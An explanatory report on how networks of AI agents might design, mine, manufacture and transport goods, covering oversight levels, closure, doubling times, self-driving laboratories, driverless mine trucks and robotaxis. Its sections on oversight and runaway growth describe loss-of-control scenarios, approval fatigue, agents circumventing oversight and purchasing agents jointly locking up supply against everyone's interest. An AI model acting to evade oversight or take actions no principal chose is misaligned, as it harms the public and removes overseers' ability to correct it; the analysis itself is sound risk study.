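# AI systems that design and build together: how they could run away, how fast, and what could limit them

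## What would it mean for AI systems to design and build things together?

An automated production network is a group of AI systems, run by one owner or by many, that design, source, make and move goods by passing work to one another. Nobody has built a complete one. Companies already run software that designs parts, laboratories where robots carry out experiments, mines with driverless trucks and factories with very few workers. People still connect these operations by placing the orders, reading the results and deciding what happens next. If software did this too, industry might grow by building its own machines, perhaps very fast, and the people it serves might find it hard to steer.

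The idea is older than modern AI. In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a factory for the Moon that would dig up lunar soil, refine it, make parts from it and use them to expand itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that the factory would start at 100 tons and produce its own mass in new machinery in one year. No one has built that either, but the study identified and quantified problems that any such network on Earth would share.

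### From drawing to delivery

A manufactured product starts as a requirement, which a designer turns into drawings and a list of materials. An AI system can propose shapes, simulate how they bear load and heat, and discard the ones that fail. If no known material will do, software can predict promising recipes for a new one and choose which to test next. Mining the raw materials involves finding the deposit, deciding which rock to dig in which order, drilling, blasting and hauling. An AI system can keep the map of the ore up to date and revise the schedule every day. Manufacturing involves working out which machine cuts which part and when, then forming, assembling and inspecting. Transport connects all these stages, and software can both drive the vehicles and decide where to send them.

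Computers have run parts of this process for half a century. Freitas and Zachary describe a system at Ingersoll-Rand in which one IBM computer directed six machine tools that could make up to sixteen kinds of part at once, with three operators and a supervisor on each shift. Matching that output manually would have taken about 30 machines and 30 operators. But Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that industrial robots could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great cost. AI matters to industry mainly because it could remove that cost and the cost of human planners.

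Such a network could include human workers as well as robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Forethought published as a rough research note, predicts an early stage in which AI systems plan the work and direct human manual workers, for example through phones that film the work and give advice during it.

### One truck, all the way round

A hypothetical company designs electric mining trucks, and parts of this example have real counterparts. Field data show that trucks on a steep haul road spend too much of each shift charging. The company's design system runs simulations, finds that a lighter battery would help more than a bigger motor, and writes a specification for a battery material that stores more energy per kilogram and tolerates desert heat. Today a chief engineer would sign that specification before anyone spent money on it.

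The specification goes to a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses an experiment, robots run it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. After hundreds of tests, the laboratory returns a working recipe that needs a lot of manganese. A head of research would normally approve the budget and the result, and a safety officer would approve the chemicals.

A mine-planning system now looks for the manganese. It schedules a rich block of ore to be dug sooner and books the drills and trucks to reach it. People have to sign off on more here than anywhere else in the loop: a geologist vouches for the estimate of what is in the ground, a mine manager approves the plan, and a government issues the permit. Even so, a single controller at Rio Tinto's operations centre in Perth can already plan the work of as many as eight drills across several mines from one console, according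 to the mining trade publisher Skillings.

With material on the way, the factory's system turns the design into a production schedule, orders the remaining parts, programs the robots and builds the trucks. A purchasing manager signs the orders and a quality engineer releases the first truck. If demand exceeds what the plant can make, a board decides whether to pay for another production line.

The trucks then haul more ore from the mine, and some of it becomes steel and batteries for more trucks. They also send back operating data, which the design system can use to start designing the next battery. The loop therefore gives the network the material to grow and the knowledge to improve.

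Haulage is the part of this that is furthest along. Caterpillar (2026) announced in June that two of its battery-electric haul trucks, out of seven being tested worldwide, were on trial at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, with a little over 100 hours of operation in the early phase. China is further ahead. Pitts, also writing for Skillings, reports 100 battery-electric trucks without cabs or drivers at the Huaneng Yimin coal mine. But Pitts treats combining driverless trucks, electric power and mine planning in one operating system as the next phase of mine automation, and even that would link only the stages inside the mine.

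The board's decision on a new production line matters more for growth than any other signature in the example, because the network can add lines only as fast as the board approves them. Software that can spend money on more capacity can make a network grow without anyone's further consent.

### Agents, and whom they serve

Each of the systems in the truck example is an agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, machines or messages. A program that takes the instruction "find a battery that survives this heat", orders tests, and orders different ones when the results disappoint is an agent, while a program that only calculates a battery's energy density is not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda to which more than 100 participants from 13 countries contributed, has a similar definition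 but adds that an agent works "with little to no human oversight". It seems better to leave that out, because an agent's owner can change how closely it is supervised from one week to the next without changing the software.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people it acts for want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and notes that these may be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A purchasing agent that drives down the price of manganese may do exactly what its mining company wants without benefiting the town beside the manganese pit. Calling a system aligned therefore requires specifying whom it is aligned with, and in a network with twenty owners there are at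 least twenty possible answers.

### Three degrees of human oversight

Human oversight is a person's practical ability to see what a system does and to approve, change or stop it in time. The amount of oversight depends on what that person actually does, whatever their official role.

In the tightest arrangement, a person reviews and approves each action before the system executes it, as the purchasing manager does in the truck example. Bengio and colleagues call this having a human in the loop. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that two AI companies, Perplexity and Anthropic, both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, meaning that users who see a stream of confirmation prompts begin to accept them without scrutiny.

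A looser arrangement is to watch the system and keep the power to stop it. Under the demanding standard set by *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should have no way to tamper with the controls. Reversal is the hard part for physical industry. Nobody can restore a blasted hillside the way a programmer restores old files, so a supervisor at a mine has to step in before the blast. Some evidence suggests that people do keep watching. Anthropic's measurements of its own agents in use suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. A supervisor with forty excavators may behave differently from these users.

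Finally, the person may be absent, meaning that nobody sees the action before it takes effect or nobody who sees it can stop it. This can happen without anyone choosing it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a passive loss of control, in which competitive pressure and trust lead people to delegate important decisions to AI systems until those decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. It contrasts this with an active loss of control, in which the systems' own behavior circumvents or opposes oversight.

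### Closure

Engineers use a measure called closure to describe how far such a network could do without the rest of the economy. Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a set of machines can produce without outside supply.

A system can reproduce itself even if none of its parts can reproduce itself alone. The mathematician John von Neumann noticed this, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the factory version of the idea back to him. In this version, specialised machines mine, refine, cut and assemble, and together they make more of every kind of machine in the set.

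Freitas and Zachary argue that full closure depends on how many new kinds of part the network needs to make each kind it already uses. If the network starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and each requires on average half a new kind, the list grows by 500, then 250, then 125, and settles at 2,000. If each requires 0.9 of a new kind, the list settles at 10,000. If each requires one or more, the list never ends and the network can never make everything it needs. Even if the list is finite, the network must also make enough of each part, and make it fast enough.

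Partial closure is more likely. Freitas and Zachary cite early studies of manufacturing in space that put the attainable figure at 90 to 96 percent, though those studies concerned factories that did not copy themselves. Outsiders would supply the rest, which engineers nicknamed "vitamin parts": microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The percentages make the network look more self-sufficient than it is, because the missing parts are light but indispensable. A haul truck can't run without its control chips, and the network's need for chips doubles each time the network does.

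Closure also depends on information. Freitas and Zachary count a factory as only partly closed if people or computers elsewhere direct it. They don't treat this as a problem, and their lunar factory could grow under remote human supervision or with people living inside it. A factory can therefore grow by copying itself while people still oversee it.

### Doubling time

If a network puts its output into more capacity, the added capacity produces output too, and growth compounds. Mathematicians call this exponential growth. With a starting size *Q*₀ and a continuous growth rate *r*, the size after *t* years is

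*Q*(*t*) = *Q*₀ × e^(*rt*),

where e is about 2.718. The doubling time is the time at which e^(*rt*) reaches 2, and that gives

doubling time = 0.693 / *r*.

A growth rate of 0.7 a year therefore means a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.7 = 0.99 years. Growth of 70 percent a year doubles the total in about a year because machines finished in January help to build more in February. A fleet of 100 trucks growing continuously at this rate would number 201 after one year, 406 after two and about 110,000 after ten, if nothing slows the growth. At 3 percent a year, closer to the growth rate of a healthy national economy, doubling takes 23 years.

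Growth depends heavily on when new machines start work. If each 100-ton lunar factory takes a year to copy itself, and the copy does nothing until it is complete, the number of factories doubles every year. After a year of setting up, nine doublings bring output to about 51,000 tons a year by the end of year ten. Freitas and Zachary also calculate what happens if every new machine starts work as soon as it is built. The doubling time then falls towards 0.69 years, and output reaches roughly a million tons a year in the same ten years.

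Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double in about a year, but says that current AI is not close to the level this would require.

For oversight, the doubling time matters relative to the time people need to react. If inspectors take six months to examine a network and order a change, a network growing at 3 percent per year is 1.5 percent bigger when the order arrives. At a growth rate of 0.7 per year, it is 42 percent bigger, and the order is based on an inspection that is out of date.

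### Two ways to run away

Runaway growth occurs when output goes back into more productive capacity faster than people can check or stop it. Runaway coordination is self-reinforcing joint behaviour by several systems that leads to a result no owner chose or can easily reverse. Either can happen without the other, though people who worry about automated industry often treat them as the same thing.

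Fast growth doesn't require AI systems to coordinate with each other. Suppose one company owns a mine, a factory and trucks, and a single planning system runs them all. The owner orders it to reinvest everything, and it does, so capacity doubles every year. The environmental review of the site takes two years, by which time the site is four times the size that the reviewers set out to assess. The system hasn't drifted from its instructions, and the owner has what they asked for, but everyone else has lost the chance to object in time.

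Coordination without growth looks different. Four mining companies each have an agent buy their batteries. After a fire at a supplier, deliveries slow a little. Each agent orders early and asks for slightly more than its company needs, as a prudent human buyer might. The queue lengthens, and each agent responds by ordering more. Within weeks, the orders cover several years of production under binding contracts, and bus companies cannot buy batteries at any price. Nobody has built any extra trucks or factories. No owner wanted this, and no single owner can undo it by backing out, because the other three would take its place in the queue.

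No AI system seized power in the battery case either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, if there is enough disruption. Bengio and colleagues define a loss-of-control scenario more narrowly, as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The battery queue does not meet that definition, because the four owners could still meet and cancel their contracts at a price. It would come closer if the owners no longer understood what their agents had signed, or if their businesses could not run for a week without them.

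The two kinds of runaway can also occur together, as in the Production Web, Andrew Critch's scenario of automated companies that trade mainly with one another. They still need different remedies. A cap on new factories would have stopped the single company in its second year but would not have helped with the batteries.

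## How much scientific and engineering design does AI now do?

Software now does much of the search for new designs in some fields. It proposes crystals, recipes and shapes by the thousand, and in self-driving laboratories it also picks the experiments. People still choose the problem, set the range the software searches, and check whether the result is what it appears to be. Checking has proved hard to automate, and most disputes over famous results have been about it.

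### One cycle of a self-driving laboratory

Suppose the battery laboratory in the truck example can vary the share of manganese in a recipe, the furnace temperature and the heating time. It has made and measured twenty recipes so far, and the best one stores 250 watt-hours per kilogram.

The cycle starts with a statistical model that predicts the result of every untried recipe and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. Its uncertainty is small for recipes similar to those the laboratory has already measured and grows as recipes become less similar.

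A rule then turns the predictions into a choice. One popular rule is expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best result so far, counting any recipe that falls short as zero. If *μ* is the predicted result for a recipe, *σ* its standard deviation and *y*\* the best result so far, then

EI = (*μ* − *y*\*) Φ(*z*) + *σ* φ(*z*), where *z* = (*μ* − *y*\*) / *σ*.

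Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. The formula gives higher scores to recipes with a high prediction and to recipes for which the model's prediction is uncertain.

For example, the model might predict 252 for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 2, and 245 for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 15. For A, *z* is 1 and the expected improvement is 2 × 0.841 + 2 × 0.242 = 2.2. For B, *z* is −0.33 and the expected improvement is −5 × 0.369 + 15 × 0.377 = 3.8. The laboratory tries B, even though it will probably turn out worse than the current best, because it could turn out much better.

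Robots then weigh and mix the powders, heat them, build a test cell and measure it. The result is only 241. Updated with this result, the model predicts 242 for recipes close to B, with a standard deviation of 4. Their expected improvement drops to 0.03, so the next experiment is A. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out or no recipe's expected improvement is large enough to justify another test.

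The first self-driving laboratory for materials research appeared less than a decade ago, and such laboratories are now common, according to *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a large one called Rainbow, in which four robotic modules carried out 3,648 syntheses of perovskite nanocrystals, tiny crystals that emit light. Rainbow searched for recipes for crystals that glow efficiently and in a pure colour at six target energies, then made the crystals in batches 30 times larger. Another robot, SPINBOT, explored ten settings in the preparation of perovskite solar cells and reached efficiencies above 23 percent, according to *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*. SPINBOT's builders had begun with a different class of solar cell, and they made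 the switch to perovskites themselves rather than leaving it to the robot.

Chemists have automated some decisions that are harder to reduce to one number. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) describes mobile robots that serve several instruments in a chemistry laboratory. Software combines two different measurements of each product, decides roughly as a chemist would whether the reaction worked, and starts the next step on its own. According to the review, scaling up is still difficult for inorganic materials that need high temperatures or many stages of processing, and battery materials often need both.

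### GNoME and A-Lab

On 29 November 2023, *Nature* published two papers that together seemed to automate the discovery of materials. One predicted a huge number of new crystals, and the other described a robotic laboratory that made them.

The predictions came from GNoME, a neural network that Google DeepMind trained to estimate a crystal's energy from its structure (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*). A crystal is stable if its atoms cannot lower their energy by rearranging into a mixture of other compounds. GNoME filtered candidate structures, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation checked the ones that passed, and the calculated energies became new training data. At the start, fewer than 6 percent of the structures that passed the filter proved stable in the calculation. After six rounds, more than 80 percent did.

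The result was 2.2 million structures that looked stable when compared with those in earlier databases. Because the new structures also compete with one another, only 381,000 were on the hull, compared with about 48,000 stable crystals known before. As evidence for the predictions, Merchant and colleagues cited 736 structures that other researchers had made independently.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined a sample of the entries and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. They drew ten entries at random and found a known related compound with essentially the same structure for each. More than 18,000 entries contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities.

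Their most damaging objection was that GNoME's entries often leave out disorder, putting two very similar metals, such as terbium and samarium, in separate fixed positions in the crystal. At the temperatures used to make such compounds, the two metals would almost certainly mix at random over the same positions, and the mixed crystal is often already known. The quantum calculation misses this because it describes matter at absolute zero, where the tendency to mix has no effect. A DeepMind spokesperson said the company stood by "all claims" in its paper, Silicon Republic reported. 404 Media noted that Cheetham and Seshadri expected the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, though they had yet to find one.

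*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. The researchers gave it a list of target compounds that computers had predicted to be stable. For each target, models trained on published papers proposed up to five recipes and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, baked them in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and took its X-ray diffraction pattern, which software used to work out what the sample contained. If less than half of the sample was the target, another program used the failed reaction to choose better ingredients. A-Lab ran for 17 days and tested 353 recipes, 30 percent of which produced their targets.

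The original A-Lab paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the diffraction patterns and concluded that A-Lab had made nothing new. Two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with disordered atoms, which the software had mistaken for the ordered versions on its target list. In other cases, a mixture of known compounds explained the pattern better. The team judged the automated analysis of diffraction patterns unreliable.

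Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, had already replied to early criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World reported that he posted further data, which he said confirmed the compounds, and conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better. Another Chemistry World article quotes the team as saying, "A human in the loop is still required."

More than two years after the paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) explained in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. They confirmed 36 compounds, judged four inconclusive, and dropped one that had mistakenly been included in the training data, leaving a score of 36 out of 57.

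This concedes the critics' point about novelty. The two sides may disagree less about identification than they seem to, because Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a material that chemists already had. Either way, A-Lab showed that robots can run a chemistry laboratory for more than two weeks without people handling the samples. The learning loop contributed less than its reputation suggests. Thirty of the 36 compounds came from recipes modelled on the published literature, and the loop found working recipes for the other six, for which the literature-based recipes had yielded nothing.

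Some of the missing checks were easy to automate. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a program that compares the geometry of crystals. Within a few seconds, it found close matches in the standard crystal database for all 43 compounds that Berkeley had reported, including two made with human help. A close match does not prove that two materials are the same, but chemists can use it to choose which known materials to compare first.

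### Predicted crystals in a real furnace

Databases of computed compounds have kept growing, and other groups have begun to test how many of the compounds can be made. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, covers 34 compounds that three large databases list as stable or nearly stable. People did the work that robots do at A-Lab. They melted the ingredients in an electric arc, baked some of the samples for a week at 1,000 °C and compared ordered and disordered models of each crystal with its diffraction pattern.

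Three of the 34 compounds formed in a predicted structure and were new to the literature. Ten came out disordered, and eleven separated into a mixture of other substances. Three more had already been reported in earlier papers. The researchers discovered this only in a later, more thorough search, because the databases' labels had missed them.

The 9 percent success rate isn't directly comparable with A-Lab's 63 percent because the two laboratories counted different things. Di Gianluca and colleagues count only ordered compounds that nobody had reported before. By that standard, A-Lab's success rate might be zero if Leeman and colleagues are right. Success also depends heavily on the choice of candidates. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier search in which Gautier's group stayed within one well-understood chemical family and made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, and another in which Narayan's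 group tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides and made none.

Software is getting better at predicting disorder. One model estimates the probability of disorder from a compound's formula alone. It gave the three new compounds probabilities of 0.20 or less, and it gave nine of the ten compounds that came out disordered probabilities above 0.5. Filtering out compounds with high probabilities would have saved a lot of furnace time, though many of the samples that separated into mixtures also had low probabilities.

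### Claude and the enzyme system

The best-known claim of 2026 comes from biology. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that agents running on its model Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, so anything that resembles it attracts attention.

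Anthropic's scientists asked AI agents to find interesting and poorly understood reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* reports that the agents narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote a report on each. In one system, from a virus that infects bacteria, the enzyme's gene sat beside a row of short, evenly spaced DNA repeats and a gene for an unknown protein.

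That article's headline overstates the evidence, since nobody knows yet what the system does. People did all the laboratory experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, and other scientists have not reviewed the results. The experiments showed that the repeats produce short RNA molecules. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that the company claims only the row of repeats and the extra protein as new.

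Within days, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questioned how independent the discovery was. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Irish Times, says that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*, in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, quotes him as saying that his group had studied this system and related molecules for four years, had regularly used Anthropic's models for three, and had given them important findings. He asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had drawn partly on his group's work. The group has not published its findings.

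Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude had not been trained on what users typed in, and that its biologists had no access to it. Outsiders can't easily verify the claim about training, and they can't compare the two findings closely until the Copenhagen group publishes. It is quite possible that both groups found the same thing separately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system, so several groups were evidently searching in the same area.

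Even in Anthropic's account, people chose the class of enzyme and did the bench work. The agents did the reading and sorting in between, which the company estimates would take an expert weeks or months. If the account is right, the agents saved a lot of time at that stage, but the remaining stage, finding out what the system does, may take much longer.

### Machine parts and chips

Mechanical design suits a self-driving laboratory because a printer can make a part from a file and a press can crush it minutes later. Adesiji and colleagues describe BEAR, a system that Gongora's group built to find tough versions of a structure called a crossed barrel. The researchers fixed the general shape and let the software vary four features. For comparison, they also tested 600 designs spread evenly over the possibilities, three times each. By choosing tests according to their expected improvement over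 the best result so far, BEAR found tougher structures with 18 times fewer experiments.

In a later study, the group fed results from computer simulations of the structure into the software before the first physical test, which cut the number of experiments by another factor of ten. BEAR is several years old, though, and several groups have since tested new algorithms on its recorded results without making new parts. The structure also had only four adjustable features, while a haul truck has thousands of parts whose designs affect one another. BEAR's results don't show how well the method would work on a design that complex.

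Google's claims about AlphaChip, the most prominent in chip design, are harder to assess. AlphaChip decides where the blocks of circuitry should go on a chip, after engineers have settled what the chip is to compute. When Google publicised the system again in 2024, Communications of the ACM asked outside experts about it. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said, "The community has not been able to verify the claims by Google". He added that nobody could call the claims wrong, and that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. Igor Markov, a specialist in chip-design software, said that Google had not answered the main concerns about its original paper. AlphaChip may work as well as Google says, but outsiders have much less evidence to check than they do for A-Lab, whose diffraction patterns anyone could reanalyse.

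### Measuring the speed-up

Researchers who want to know how much a self-driving laboratory helps usually run the search twice, once with the software choosing and once with some reference method. They set a target performance and count experiments. The acceleration factor is

AF = *n*(reference) / *n*(automated),

where each *n* is the number of experiments needed to reach the target. If the reference method needs 120 experiments and the automated loop needs 20, the factor is 6.

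Adesiji and colleagues collected the published figures, which range from 1.3 to 100, and found that the median is also six. The advantage tends to grow with the number of things the software can vary, because a blind search wastes more effort when there are more possible combinations.

The reference method is usually random choice, which is more effective than it sounds. A laboratory that picked recipes at random would have an even chance of finding one of the best 1 percent within 69 experiments, because the probability that *n* experiments all miss is 0.99^*n*. With an acceleration factor of 6, it would need about 12 experiments.

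Few studies have compared the software with chemists, who don't choose experiments at random. In one exercise with a single temperature to set, experts needed 13 or 14 trials, about 1.3 times as many as the software's 10. A harder contest, with ten dimensions, compared the software with 50 expert chemists at raising the yield of one reaction. The chemists' yields were 15 percent higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the software was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the experts found. The chemists' early lead makes sense because they had years of knowledge and the software started with none.

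The factor also depends on the target. BEAR's factor of 18 is for matching the best design in the grid of 600. If the target is the best design BEAR itself found, the same experiment gives a factor of 56. The highest factor in the collection, 100, comes from a simulated search in a model fitted to earlier data. Only seven of the 33 factors that Adesiji and colleagues list come from laboratories that physically ran the experiments.

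Another measure, the enhancement factor, compares the best results after an equal number of experiments. For BEAR it was only 1.2, so the large saving in experiments came with a modest gain in toughness. This may be the more important number for estimating how fast machines could improve. The gain typically peaks after 10 to 20 experiments for each thing the software can vary and then shrinks, because even a random search eventually finds good recipes.

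Neither measure includes time. Robots also save time by working faster and longer than people, and one automated line for solar cells can make and test an estimated 216 devices in a working day. But experiments are only part of a project. If a new battery takes five years to reach the market, and finding the recipe takes one of those years, searching six times faster saves ten months and makes the whole project 1.2 times faster.

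### From a few grams to a factory

The other four years are spent on work that starts after the search ends. In the truck example, once the self-driving laboratory returns a promising recipe, someone must first establish what the powder is and how pure it is. A-Lab accepted a recipe once the target made up more than half of the sample, and many of its samples contained prominent by-products. A battery maker would want almost no by-products and for another laboratory to get the same result from the same recipe.

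The material then has to work in a device. A-Lab produces several grams at a time, which Szymanski and colleagues consider enough for device tests. If the truck battery must survive 2,000 charges and each charge and discharge takes four hours, one full test lasts 8,000 hours, or eleven months. Engineers can shorten the test by running the cells hotter or harder, but they can then be less confident in the result. Software can reduce the number of tests by choosing which cells to test, though each chosen cell still has to go through its cycles. In one study that Adesiji and colleagues list, which replayed recorded data on battery life, random choice needed two to five times as many experiments as the software.

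The next step is to make the material in larger batches. One haul truck's battery might need five tonnes of a material that the laboratory made five grams at a time. That is a million-fold increase, compared with 30-fold for Rainbow. A large kiln heats powder less evenly than a small crucible, and ingredients that mix well in a cup may clump in a drum, so process engineers usually build a pilot plant and adjust the recipe again. A cheaper grade of manganese may also contain impurities that the laboratory's manganese did not.

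Meanwhile the truck maker tests complete battery packs for fire, vibration and desert heat, and regulators examine the results. If the packs pass, the company orders production equipment, signs supply contracts and starts the line. It may then spend months reducing the share of defective cells before it can deliver in volume.

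## How far do mines, factories and vehicles run without people?

Haul trucks in some mines, taxis in a growing number of cities and certain factory processes now run with nobody at the controls. They work because a company has limited the situations the machine faces, usually by controlling which roads it uses or by giving it the same part in the same place every time. The company also keeps people on hand to handle anything else. Joining these operations has gone more slowly than automating each one, and much of what companies exchange still depends on agreements that people made.

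### Driverless trucks in mines

GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) reports 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines worldwide in July 2026. GlobalData's count a year earlier was 3,832, according to GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector 2025* (2025), so the total grew by 48 percent. Nearly all the growth was in China, where the number rose from 2,090 to 3,843. The rest of the world added 99 trucks, an increase of about 6 percent.

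The number running without drivers is probably lower, because the count includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have someone at the wheel. Some of the growth may also come from analysts finding trucks that were already there. *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) quotes GlobalData's head of mining research as saying that the number "identified" in China had risen rapidly.

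Most mines have no autonomous or remote-controlled machines. Robarts reports that autonomous, autonomous-ready and remote-controlled equipment made up 4.2 percent of the world's main mining machines in late 2025, up from less than 1 percent in 2020. Ten mines had 30 percent of this equipment, and Baishihu, a Chinese coal mine, had 420 such trucks.

The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes a fleet of more than 50 trucks that follow pre-set courses at Greater Nammuldi, a Rio Tinto iron ore mine in Western Australia. Each truck slows down and stops on its own, using lasers and radars at both ends to detect obstacles. If a large rock falls off one truck, the next truck stops before reaching it.

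The trucks use a different method, a shared virtual map, to avoid other vehicles. Everything that enters the autonomous zone carries precise GPS and appears on the map with a safety buffer around it, and the trucks slow or stop to stay out of the buffer. Before the reporter's car could pass the gate, a controller had to confirm by radio that the car was visible on the map. A screen in the car showed the route each truck was about to take, and every vehicle had a red button that could stop the system. The few trucks that still had drivers worked in a separate part of the mine.

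Mines automated haulage early largely because, unlike public roads, they have gates and shared maps of this kind. Evans similarly explains in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* that trucks repeat their routes in a controlled environment, while drilling, blasting and maintenance are less predictable. More than 90 percent of Rio Tinto's trucks in the Pilbara region are autonomous. But Li Binghao, a mining technology researcher whom Evans interviewed, expects underground mines to stay only partly autonomous for the foreseeable future.

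Small problems can still stop the trucks. Rough ground halted a couple of them during the BBC's visit, and others have lost their grip on wet roads. The trucks also need a fast connection to the control room. MINE, a trade magazine, reports that even minor network delays can shut equipment down as a precaution.

About 400 people are on site at Greater Nammuldi at any one time. Some former truck drivers now operate excavators, loaders and bulldozers, so people may still load the driverless trucks. Others moved to the operations centre in Perth, 1,500 kilometres away, which has about one controller for every 25 trucks.

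Watching 25 trucks is demanding in a different way from driving one. Robin Burgess-Limerick of the University of Queensland, who has studied incidents that mines reported to regulators, told the BBC that controllers can have too much to do and that workers in the field can lose track of what the machines are doing. Some workers take risks in front of a truck because they have come to trust that it will stop. Sharon Parker, who studies work and technology, warned in Evans's article that overseers may become complacent and miss a fault. This resembles the approval fatigue that AI companies have found among software users, though here the fault may be in a machine weighing hundreds of tonnes. On Rio Tinto's railway, an autonomous train ran into a broken-down train, but the workers who had been repairing it got out before the collision.

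New sites tend to start cautiously. In July 2026, a gold mine in Western Australia began running six converted trucks without safety drivers, but only on the day shift, while its staff learned enough to run them at night. *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026), from the supplier, EACON Mining Technology, describes long testing beforehand, some of it at another location.

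Once a mine has done this groundwork, engineers can convert its existing trucks to run without drivers faster than factories could build new ones. *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (The Construction Index, 2026) reports that the Roy Hill iron ore mine converted all 78 of its trucks. The mine's owner and its supplier say these trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes. Komatsu introduced the first commercial system in 2008 but took until 2026 to reach 1,000 trucks of the largest class, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck*. China's count of driverless trucks of all sizes rose by 1,753 in a single year.

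### Taxis and lorries on public roads

Driverless electric taxis operate commercially in more than 20 cities worldwide, according to the IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). The largest operator in the United States is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo's service covered 13 metropolitan areas at the start of September 2026. California's regulator publishes the most detailed data. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state that month, 50 percent more than a year earlier.

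A Waymo robotaxi does all the steering, braking and accelerating. In an ambiguous situation, such as a blocked lane or unexpected roadworks, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who usually answers within seconds. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a Reuters report on the company's reply to questions from Congress, explains that the car can reject the answer. Only a special team in the United States can remotely move a stopped car, at 3 kilometres an hour for a short distance, and Waymo said the team had never done so outside training.

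In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of these assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* puts this at roughly one for every 41 cars and adds that about half of the assistants were in the Philippines. The ratio is not directly comparable with Rio Tinto's one controller for every 25 trucks, because the controllers in Perth monitor their fleet, while Waymo's assistants respond only when a car requests help. The assistants therefore provide little human oversight. Waymo defends this as a safety feature because it leaves decisions in traffic to the computer in the car, but a car that makes a mistake with high confidence may never request help.

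How far such a service can grow depends partly on how much help its cars need. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California between July and September, or one for every 206 miles. That is about 73 an hour across the state. The cars drove 18 percent further than in the previous quarter, and the number of stops grew in proportion. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, but if this pattern continues, a fleet that drives twice as far will stop for help twice as many times. The company could hire more assistants, have them respond faster or improve the software so that the cars need help less often, but only better software would make the fleet less dependent on people.

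The cars carried no passenger for 47.9 percent of those miles. They still needed help on the empty miles, and more mileage does not necessarily mean more useful work.

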